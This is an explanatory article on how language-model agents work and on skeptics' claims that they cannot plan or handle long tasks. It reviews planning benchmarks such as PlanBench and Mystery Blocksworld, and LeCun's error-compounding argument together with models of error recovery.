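# Skeptics' predictions of language-model agent failure and how they have held up

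## What language-model agents are and what skeptics said about them

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by running a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses again, until the task ends. The idea reached the general public in the spring of 2023, and companies now sell agents for programming, research, customer service and everyday errands. From 2022 on, well-known critics doubted that language models could do this kind of work. Some said the models could not plan. Others said agents would go wrong on long tasks, could not operate a computer dependably, or would stay too unreliable for real work.

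### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a passage, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. The finished model answers a user's question one token at a time, adding each token to the text so far before producing the next.

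Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no loop to call it again. A model can write a request to search the web, but another program has to run the search.

That other program is the scaffold. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how one works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the agent's working folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This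 repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

So the agent's working record of what it has done is mostly this growing text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, which limits how long the text can get. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The agent loses any details the shorter version leaves out unless it looks them up again.

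Even small choices in a scaffold can also affect how well a model acts. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a programming agent that made mistakes with relative file paths (addresses that depend on the current folder) after it had moved to another folder. The engineers stopped the mistakes, without changing the model, by making the tool accept only full paths.

Anthropic also distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model only completes each step. The dispute with the skeptics is mostly about agents in this stricter sense, because a workflow leaves the model little to plan.

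Developers have not settled on a vocabulary, and many say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the machinery that runs the loop, but acknowledges that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" refers to everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for judging skeptics' predictions because an agent can improve through changes to its model or to the software around it. A critic who said "language models cannot do this" may have meant the model alone.

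### One errand, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a dental check-up next week, after four o'clock, with a dentist who accepts their insurance. The scaffold gives the model access to the user's calendar, web search, a browser and a way to message the user.

The model first needs a plan, even if it never writes one down. A sensible plan is to read the calendar, search for nearby dentists, discard those who do not accept the insurance, and then look for free slots. An agent can fail at this stage by leaving out the insurance. It may then find a convenient Tuesday slot at a practice the user cannot afford, however carefully it carries out the later steps.

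Then the agent has to carry the plan out. It opens the booking page, picks a date, fills in a name and presses a button. Even with a sound plan, it may click on the neighboring slot, or type the day first into a form that expects the month first.

Suppose another patient takes the slot while the agent is filling in the form. The site reloads the page with a small notice in red. The scaffold passes the page to the model, including the notice, but the model still has to recognize that the notice means the booking failed. If it doesn't, the agent will enter a nonexistent appointment in the calendar and tell the user that the booking succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The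 guide also warns that mistakes can spread and compound over many steps, so agents need to check the actual state of things as they go.

Finally, the agent must know when to stop. It can stop too early, mistaking a submitted form for a confirmed appointment when the dental practice still needs a reply by email. It can also continue too long, booking a second dentist to be safe or repeatedly reloading the same full schedule. Designers commonly cap the number of steps, which limits the damage and the bill but doesn't help the agent complete the booking.

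One successful run of this errand would be weak evidence that an agent can do it reliably, because a model's output varies from run to run. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A buyer can therefore learn very little about an agent's reliability from a demonstration video, even a genuine one.

### The first public agents

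The public first met such agents through two small hobby projects. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small company that applies video-game techniques in other fields, put AutoGPT online on March 30, 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, released BabyAGI at about the same time. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Nakajima had been trying to build an automated start-up founder (*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). Both projects ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

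At every step, AutoGPT prompted the model to fill in the same form, with fields for thoughts, reasoning, plan, criticism and next command. Han Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, reproduces one such step from an agent meant to build web applications with Vue, a programming framework. The model proposed checking for a newer version of Vue, wrote a three-line plan, put "None" under criticism and issued a Google search. The program then prompted the user to approve either that command or a batch of commands in advance. AutoGPT saved past steps in a searchable store and could add material from them to later prompts.

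BabyAGI was even simpler. Nakajima, writing as yoheinakajima in *BabyAGI*, counted 105 lines of actual code. One prompt created tasks, another put them in order and a third was meant to execute them, and the cycle repeated until the list was empty or the program hit a limit. But LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide from the makers of a popular toolkit for linking model calls, shows that without tools the early script produces a list of tasks and no concrete results. Kahn likewise reported that Nakajima's original did not act on its own output; other developers added that part.

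AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars, a sort of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub within seven days, but users were reporting agents that looped all night. Xiao also put the cost of a small task at $14.40, from 50 steps at 28.8 cents each. That assumes every step fills GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens, so it is closer to a maximum for a 50-step task than to an average. His other complaint about cost is harder to answer. AutoGPT could not save a successful sequence of steps for reuse, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe and then wanted one for Thanksgiving had to pay for the whole search again.

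Xiao blamed the loops on the small set of functions AutoGPT offered the model and on GPT-4's poor ability to break a large problem into pieces those functions could handle. The evidence was thin, consisting of users' posts, a reading of the source code, and some arithmetic. But the diagnosis separates faults in the scaffold from faults in the model, and much of the later argument uses the same distinction.

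Agents of that generation could evidently do some well-defined tasks. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) tested an AutoGPT-style agent on a set of online decision tasks and found that, with GPT-4, it beat baseline models that other researchers had trained specifically for those tasks by imitation. But progress stalled on the larger promise that a user could type an open-ended goal and walk away. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that April that the important questions from then on would be what agents were best suited for and how robust they would be on the long tail of unusual tasks.

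### Reasoning training

The models of 2023 tended to commit to an answer as they wrote it. Developers sought to change that with reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after a long written chain of thought. A developer gives the model a hard problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, the program scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

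OpenAI brought the method to wide notice in September 2024 with a model called o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing. These are close to the abilities AutoGPT had lacked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published more details of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the gains to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, without the need for people to annotate large numbers of worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, explains that the experimental version, R1-Zero, was rewarded by fixed rules. The answer had to match or the code had to run correctly, and the output had to follow the required format. During training, R1-Zero began to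 stop mid-solution and reconsider its work, though nobody had told it to.

Better reasoning did not immediately produce better agents. At its release, DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports no large improvement over the company's earlier model on software engineering tests. Developers have since extended reinforcement learning to whole agent runs. In the setup Hugging Face describes, software runs many agent loops in parallel, scores them, and uses the scores to update the model. This works most directly when a program can do the scoring. Checking whether code passes a test is easy to automate, but judging whether someone's errand went well is much harder.

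A skeptic can hold that language models do not truly reason and still be wrong about which tasks they will complete. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison disliked the term "reasoning" because it has no robust definition for language models, but he accepted that the new models could handle prompts that call for backtracking.

### What the skeptics claimed

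Skeptical statements that sound alike can make very different claims. An impossibility claim says that a class of systems cannot ever do something. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made one in 2024 when he and his colleagues argued that standard language models cannot, by themselves, plan or check their own plans. No number of failed attempts can prove such a claim, but a clear success by a system of the right class would refute it. Whether a success refutes Kambhampati's claim therefore depends on what counts as a model planning "by itself".

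At the start of 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, predicted that companies would hype agents throughout the year and that the agents would remain far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. This forecast is easier to test than an undated one because it covers a specific year, but judging it still requires deciding what counts as "far from reliable."

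Xiao's April 2023 judgment that AutoGPT was far from a practical solution is a present-state claim about what the system could do then, so no agent built in 2026 can refute it. He wasn't pessimistic about agents, which he called a promising direction for AI in the same article. Present-state claims cause trouble mostly when people retell them and turn "this agent gets stuck in loops" into the general claim "agents get stuck in loops."

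The skeptics' claims fall into four groups, about planning, long tasks, computer use and reliability. Kambhampati is the main critic of agents' planning, meaning their ability to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a stated goal. The main critic on long tasks is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that a small chance of error at each token compounds until a long output is almost sure to go wrong. No one critic is behind the claims about computer use, the operation of ordinary software through screen, mouse and keyboard, but Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed it in October 2025 among the things agents could not do. Marcus is the main critic of agents' reliability, meaning how often and how consistently they succeed on repeated tries at the same kind of task.

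## The case that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati came to language models from automated planning, a field that builds programs to search through possible sequences of actions. He saw nothing like this search in language models, and in the summer of 2022 his research group began testing them on planning problems.

### Retrieval in place of search

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes a language model as a greatly enlarged n-gram model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of earlier ones. A language model rebuilds something like a stored record one token at a time and may mix in pieces of others, whereas a database returns the record exactly. Kambhampati calls this rebuilding "universal approximate retrieval" and thinks it accounts for both the inventiveness of these models and their fabrications.

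Kambhampati divides planning into two parts. A planner needs to know which actions are available, what each requires and what each changes. It then has to arrange some of those actions in a sequence in which no step interferes with another. Language models have been trained on enough text to be very good at the first part. A model asked for a wedding plan will mention the venue, the caterer and the invitations in a sensible order, but nobody follows such a plan line by line, so nobody finds out whether its steps work together. In his view, many papers that reported planning by language models used tasks whose steps barely interact, or left a person to fix the conflicts.

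Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, also argue from computing time. A model spends the same time on each token, however hard the question. No procedure can determine in finite time, for every theorem and set of premises in first-order logic, whether the theorem follows from the premises. Yet a model asked such a yes-or-no question will answer as quickly as if asked for the capital of France, so the paper concludes that it must be guessing. The natural objection is that a model can spend more time on harder problems by writing out intermediate steps. The paper responds in a footnote that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That answer is weak, and it leaves unclear whether the group meant its claim to cover models trained to reason at length.

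Kambhampati did not think correct answers alone could show that a language model can plan, because it might have memorized them. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask it may have learned something about the candidate, but now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied the question banks. He needed a test that a model could not pass from memory, however much it had read.

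### Blocksworld and how a program checks a plan

Blocksworld is a standard toy problem in automated planning. A hand moves colored blocks, one at a time, between a table and stacks. The hand must be empty to lift a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a test suite that Kambhampati's group built for language models, includes an example with four blocks. Red sits on blue, and yellow sits on orange. The goal is to put orange on red. Orange cannot move until yellow is off it, so the shortest plan has four steps.

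Planners read such problems in a formal language called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file defines the actions and the kinds of facts that can hold. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, such as `(on yellow orange)`, and the goal.

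Checking a plan takes no search at all. The group used a validator called VAL, which starts from the initial facts, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. For the four-block problem, it would go through these steps:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
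| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

After the last action, VAL compares the resulting facts with the goal. It would reject a plan that began with "pick up orange", because orange is not yet clear. GPT-4 gave a valid six-step plan for this problem, though it needlessly moved red to the table before stacking orange on red. The plan fails only if the task requires the most efficient one.

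### PlanBench and the test with the names removed

PlanBench grew to about 26,250 prompts from Blocksworld and Logistics, in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. A typical prompt gives the rules in plain English, shows one solved problem and asks for a plan to solve another. The problems are small. Corrêa and colleagues note that PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps.

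Eight kinds of test cover different parts of planning. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34.3% of the 600 Blocksworld problems and an optimal plan for 33%. When the prompt supplied a sequence of actions and asked only for the resulting state, GPT-4 was right 31.8% of the time. This suggests that it did not find its plans by working out what each action would do, although it could also have made slips in writing out a full description of the state. GPT-4 also did not do reliably better on problems with short solutions, whereas a program that searches for plans would be expected to.

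The more telling test is Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic of the original but changes the names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The goal of having the orange block on the red one becomes having object c "crave" object a. The prompt still states every rule needed to solve the problem, and a conventional planner treats the two versions identically. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowing a particular domain. The disguise keeps a language model from drawing on what the web contains about stacking blocks.

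Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran both versions on the early GPT models, and Kambhampati and colleagues later added newer ones. With one solved example in the prompt, the models solved these shares of the problems:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 4% |
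| GPT-4o | 28% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 1% |

Without the example, Claude 3 Opus did even better on the ordinary version, solving 356 of 600 problems, but it solved none of the disguised ones. The group often quoted a figure of about 12% for GPT-4, which is an average across the group's domains, including the disguised ones. Of 50 people who each tried one ordinary Blocksworld problem, 39 found a valid plan.

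Words like "attack" and "feast" may mislead a model as well as deprive it of clues. They can even trigger a safety stop, as in a Gemini 1.5 Pro answer to a Mystery Blocksworld prompt reproduced in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). But GPT-4 did no better on a version the group made with random strings in place of the misleading words, solving 12 of 600 problems with an example and none without. People seem to cope with the changed words, though the sample is very small. In a talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) reported that all five participants in a study solved a Mystery problem, with a $15 bonus for success. Together, the results strongly suggest that GPT-4's successes depended heavily on familiar words. They are weaker evidence that it was recalling stored plans, since a system could reason a little and still need familiar words to do it.

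The group also tried to help the models. Adding an example that tracked the state after each action raised the number of problems GPT-4 solved only from 206 to 214, but from 26 to 54 on the disguised version. Further training on 1,000 solved problems raised GPT-3's success rate from 1% to about 20%. Valmeekam and colleagues call that a limited effect, and Kambhampati adds that even a large one would prove little, because such training merely turns planning into retrieval. This reply makes his position harder to refute, because if success on familiar kinds of problem always counts as memory, only success on fresh problems with unfamiliar names can count against it.

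### Whether a model can correct itself

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. In graph coloring, where no two connected points may share a color, a program can check a solution by looking at each connection once. Several research groups therefore hoped that language models could improve their answers by criticizing them. Kambhampati replied that checking should be no easier than solving for a program that retrieves answers instead of computing them.

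*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. The model proposed a plan and a separate call to the same model judged it, repeating until the judge approved or 15 rounds had passed. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single try, 55 with self-criticism and 88 when the plan validator VAL did the judging. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 plans that were wrong at the end of the self-criticism run.

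*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test of self-criticism to more domains. Criticizing its own answers lowered GPT-4's score from 16% to 2% on graph coloring, from 5% to 3% on an arithmetic puzzle, and from 4% to zero on Mystery Blocksworld. In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so it discarded good answers and went on to worse ones. An external checker improved scores in every domain, even when it gave little explanation for its verdicts. Asking the same question up to 25 times, with the checker picking out any correct answer, raised the score on ordinary Blocksworld to 72%.

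Kambhampati concluded that self-verification makes performance worse. It did in three of the four domains, but in ordinary Blocksworld self-verification raised the score from 40% to 55%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts may explain part of that gain.

The finding also depended on elicitation, the effort put into getting a system to perform at its best. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told models from October 2024 to check a plan much as VAL does, by testing each action's preconditions in turn and writing out the next state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 89.5% on Blocksworld with no outside checker. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, using eight worked critiques and a vote among five judgments. When the researchers removed the rules of Blocksworld, the step-by-step instructions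 and the order to verify each action from the critique prompt, Gemini's final score on a harder set with up to seven blocks fell from 79.5% to 57.5%, hardly better than with no criticism. Gemini's score on Mystery Blocksworld also rose, from 22% to 38%, but the model still failed most of these disguised problems. The claim that models cannot check plans was therefore too strong even for models of that period, though GPT-4 had checked them badly with the original group's prompts.

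### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati proposes using language models to suggest plans and a separate system to decide whether to accept them. In his group's LLM-Modulo framework, the model drafts a plan and, if necessary, translates it into a format the critics can read. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each precondition holds or the total stays within a budget. Soft critics assess matters such as style and may themselves be language models. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the model revises the plan until it passes every hard critic's check or reaches the limit on rounds.

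People help write the rules and clarify the request, but the framework deliberately keeps them out of this loop. Kambhampati worries about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading its questioner's body language. A person who knows the answer and keeps telling a model to try again may be doing the planning without noticing.

If the critics never approve an invalid plan, the framework never outputs one. It is not guaranteed to find a plan that exists, because the model may never suggest it. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each of three domains and sent the errors VAL found back to the model for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the Logistics problems, but only 10% of the disguised Blocksworld problems. Together with the problems GPT-4 had already solved, the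 82% implies a Blocksworld total of roughly 88%, the same as in the self-criticism experiment with VAL.

Even GPT-4's faulty plans had some value as starting points. When the group passed its Blocksworld plans to LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. In the disguised version, GPT-4's plans did not reduce the number of search steps.

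### From blocks to travel

*TravelPlanner* (2024) tests agents on travel itineraries, which are much closer than Blocksworld to what people ask an assistant to do. Its 1,225 requests are grouped by trip length and number of fixed requirements. An agent has to meet the user's stated needs, such as a $1,400 budget for three days, and common-sense expectations, such as some variety in the sights. Normally it must also look up flights, restaurants and hotels, but in an easier mode the prompt supplies all that information and the agent only has to plan.

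*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) cites best results of 4.4% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, even in the easier mode. Poor searching cannot explain those scores. However, the scoring is strict, because an otherwise good itinerary fails if it breaks one requirement.

Kambhampati's group turned the requirements into critics and reported about six times the baseline score within ten rounds, even with GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports gains with newer models of about 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The critics therefore also helped with requests written in ordinary language rather than PDDL, although someone still had to program the checks.

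### What the claim covers

"Language models cannot plan" is shorthand for a narrower claim, that they cannot plan by themselves. Kambhampati recommends pairing a model with a sound checker, and his group had already described automated programming as following this pattern, so a coding agent that succeeds by running tests is not a clear counterexample. The position also allows that a model can supply useful planning knowledge and that an agent can act. Kambhampati and colleagues cite AutoGPT as a system that can call outside services, but they accuse enthusiasts of confusing acting with planning, since being able to take an action does not ensure that a series of actions will reach the goal.

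The main scores count any valid plan, even if it is longer than necessary, so a later model could refute the claim without finding the shortest one.

The group's wording shifts between two claims, that models rarely produce valid plans and that they cannot guarantee valid ones. High scores would refute only the first. But people also fail to meet the standard set by the second, since 11 of the 50 participants in the Blocksworld study did not produce a valid plan.

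The testable version of the claim is that a model working alone will seldom find a valid plan for new problems in which the names give no hints. This was true of every model in the group's tables up to mid-2024. Corrêa and colleagues have since tested this claim on reasoning models, using much larger problems, and concluded that it no longer holds.

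## The case that errors compound until long tasks fail

Yann LeCun's best-known objection to language models is that a long answer consists of many small choices, and the chance of getting them all right shrinks toward zero as the answer grows. The objection applies even to a model that starts well, whereas Kambhampati doubted that a model could find a sound plan.

### The formula

LeCun's target is the autoregressive language model, the kind that writes its answer token by token. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, pictured every possible answer as a path through a branching tree of tokens. A smaller tree inside it holds the correct answers. At each token the model has some probability e of stepping out of the smaller tree, and an answer of n tokens is correct only if the model stays inside every time:

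P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The result falls quickly with length:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Better training can lower the error rate e, but halving it only doubles the length a model can reach at a given success rate. To go from 100 tokens to 10,000, developers would have to cut the error rate a hundredfold. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

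He did not give a value for e. At 1%, a model would write a flawless 500-token page less than once in a hundred tries, which seems inconsistent with the prose models were already producing in 2024. The true rate of serious errors must be lower, but without a way to estimate it, the argument doesn't predict the length at which agents should start to fail. Almost any success is consistent with a small enough e.

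### What the formula assumes

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions behind it. The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that they can't be repaired afterward.

Some tokens are harder to get right than others. Almost any model can finish the phrase "the United States of", but a figure in a tax return may depend on a receipt 50 pages earlier. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They give these key tokens one error rate and all the others a much lower one. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the other tokens are always right, the chance of an answer with no errors is 40%. If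 all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be 0.004%.

Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text and may even level off, in which case the risk of failure levels off too. They have not fitted this model to data, and it suits long essays better than long agent tasks. An essay may rest on a limited number of decisions, but an agent processing 500 invoices has to make new decisions for each one. If the number of key decisions grows in proportion to the length of the task, the chance of success again falls exponentially, though at a slower rate.

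LeCun acknowledges that he assumes errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. When he showed the slide again in September 2025, it included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

When errors depend on one another, long tasks can be more or less likely to succeed. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of its 100-token answers will be free of errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent. But a mistake also stays in the model's context and can mislead it later. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) represents this with an error rate that grows by a fixed proportion at each step. A rate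 that starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.01 at each step reaches 2.7% by step 100. The paper offers this only as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

The most important assumption is that a model cannot repair its errors. A model cannot delete a token it has produced, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation. But a model can write that its last line was wrong and give a different answer, and an agent can restore a file or cancel a booking. Arbuzov and colleagues credit the writer Gwern with pointing out in 2023 that such corrections contradict the idea that the chance of error only rises.

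LeCun could reply that an answer containing both a slip and its correction never left the tree of correct answers. Errors are then permanent by definition, because no continuation can be correct once an answer leaves the tree. But e is then the chance of a fatal error, which may be far smaller than the chance of an ordinary slip, and nobody can estimate it by counting slips. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. One wrong token is fatal if the output must match a target exactly, but in most language tasks an error is fatal only if it commits the model to a meaning from which it can no longer reach the target.

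### When an agent can recover

A simple model of recovery has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes off with probability e, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. If p is the chance of being on track now, the chance after the next step is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

Over many steps p settles at the value where departures and returns balance, so that pe = (1 − p)r. This gives

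p = r/(e + r)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the long-run share of correct states is 95%, and it stays there however long the run continues. With the error rate fixed at 1%, the chance of being on track at the end depends heavily on r:

| Recovery rate per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
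| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |

At a recovery rate of 20%, an agent will go off track nine or ten times in 1,000 steps and take about five steps to get back each time. The chance that it never errs is still 0.004%, as LeCun's formula predicts, but the chance that it is right at the end is 95%. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) gives the formula as the probability of being correct at every step, but a customer who orders a working program usually cares only whether it works on delivery.

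Miranda proposes testing the two-state model against LeCun's formula on systems that include a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model try again. He reports no measurements. He argues that if the two-state model fits better, researchers should compare autoregressive models with and without a verifier rather than give up on autoregressive models.

The value of r has to be measured, and it was probably low for some early systems. GPT-4, for example, had approved most of its own faulty Blocksworld plans. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when a prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. Because one added word was enough for the models to notice their mistakes, they already had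 the ability to find them, and developers may be able to raise r even if models make errors just as often.

### Tasks that allow no recovery

An agent cannot undo some errors, such as paying a fraudster, deleting a file that has no backup, or emailing the user's medical details to the wrong clinic. It also cannot recover from a mistake that goes unnoticed until too late, as when the user learns only from the bill that their insurance doesn't cover the dentist the agent booked. When a task requires an exact string, one wrong character can make it fail, as when the agent types a long password into a form that locks after one wrong try.

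Even a small share of fatal errors makes the chance of staying on track fall exponentially again. If one error in a hundred is fatal, the agent with a 1% error rate and a 20% recovery rate is on track in about 87% of runs after 1,000 steps, but in only about 37% after 10,000. LeCun's formula therefore describes fatal errors reasonably well, and if they occur at a constant rate, agents' measured success should fall exponentially on very long tasks. Scaffolds can make fewer errors fatal by keeping backups or asking the user to approve a payment.

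### Multiplication and other chains of steps

In support of his formula, LeCun cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems with many dependent steps. The tasks were long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two that are next to each other. GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, but scores on all three tasks fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

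The group then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out intermediate steps did not help with larger problems either.

Dziri and colleagues also compared the models' working with the correct working. The models usually handled single steps well, but wrong values from earlier steps made later ones wrong. In four-digit by two-digit multiplications, however, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. The group suspects that the models had memorized many products rather than deliberately corrected their errors, but the result still shows that a model can make a mistake along the way and reach the right answer.

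Dziri and colleagues back up these tests with two proofs. One covers tasks that apply the same operation n separate times and combine the results. It shows that if errors are independent, the combining step is perfect, and wrong intermediate results seldom lead to the right answer, the chance of success falls roughly as (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate, much as in LeCun's formula.

The other proof covers tasks in which each result feeds the next operation, and it allows for recovery with a probability of at most c. The chance of success then falls toward a limit of at most c/(c + ε), which is the two-state formula with different symbols. Dziri and colleagues get a limit near zero by assuming that c is much smaller than ε. That is reasonable in their setting, because recovery there means that a wrong input happens to give the right output. A system that checks for its own mistakes could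 have a c much larger than ε, and the same bound would then permit a 95% success rate. The proofs also apply to anything that performs such steps with some error, including a person who multiplies on paper without checking the work.

Tools can avoid both results. A calculator does the multiplication and brings ε close to zero. Longer reasoning helps if the model uses the extra text to find and fix mistakes, which the written-out steps of 2023 were not designed to do. Dziri and colleagues recommend adding planning modules and methods that refine an answer repeatedly.

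### A limit from computing time

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes a stronger claim on different grounds. Its argument is close to Kambhampati's point that a model spends the same time on every token. A model performs roughly N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, regardless of its content, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For example, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt.

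According to Sikka and Sikka's theorem, a model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a prompt containing a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the computation, so the theorem does not predict how often answers will be wrong.

The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which establishes that computers can solve some problems only with substantially more time. The theorem doesn't show that any particular task is one of these problems, and the paper's examples are weak. For example, multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by the paper's own estimate the model performs at least 4n⁴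 × d operations, which is more than enough.

Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 routes to compare, but a standard method that reuses partial results needs only about 400 million operations, far fewer than the small Llama model used for 17 tokens. The model may still be unable to do either task, but a shortage of operations wouldn't be the reason.

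Longer reasoning also increases the total computation, because the model runs the whole computation again for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka briefly discuss reasoning models and say that "intuitively" they don't expect such models to escape the limit. One reason they give is that each pass has the same limit as before, but this overlooks how computation adds up across passes. The other is that developers allow too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is a fair practical concern, but larger token budgets would ease it.

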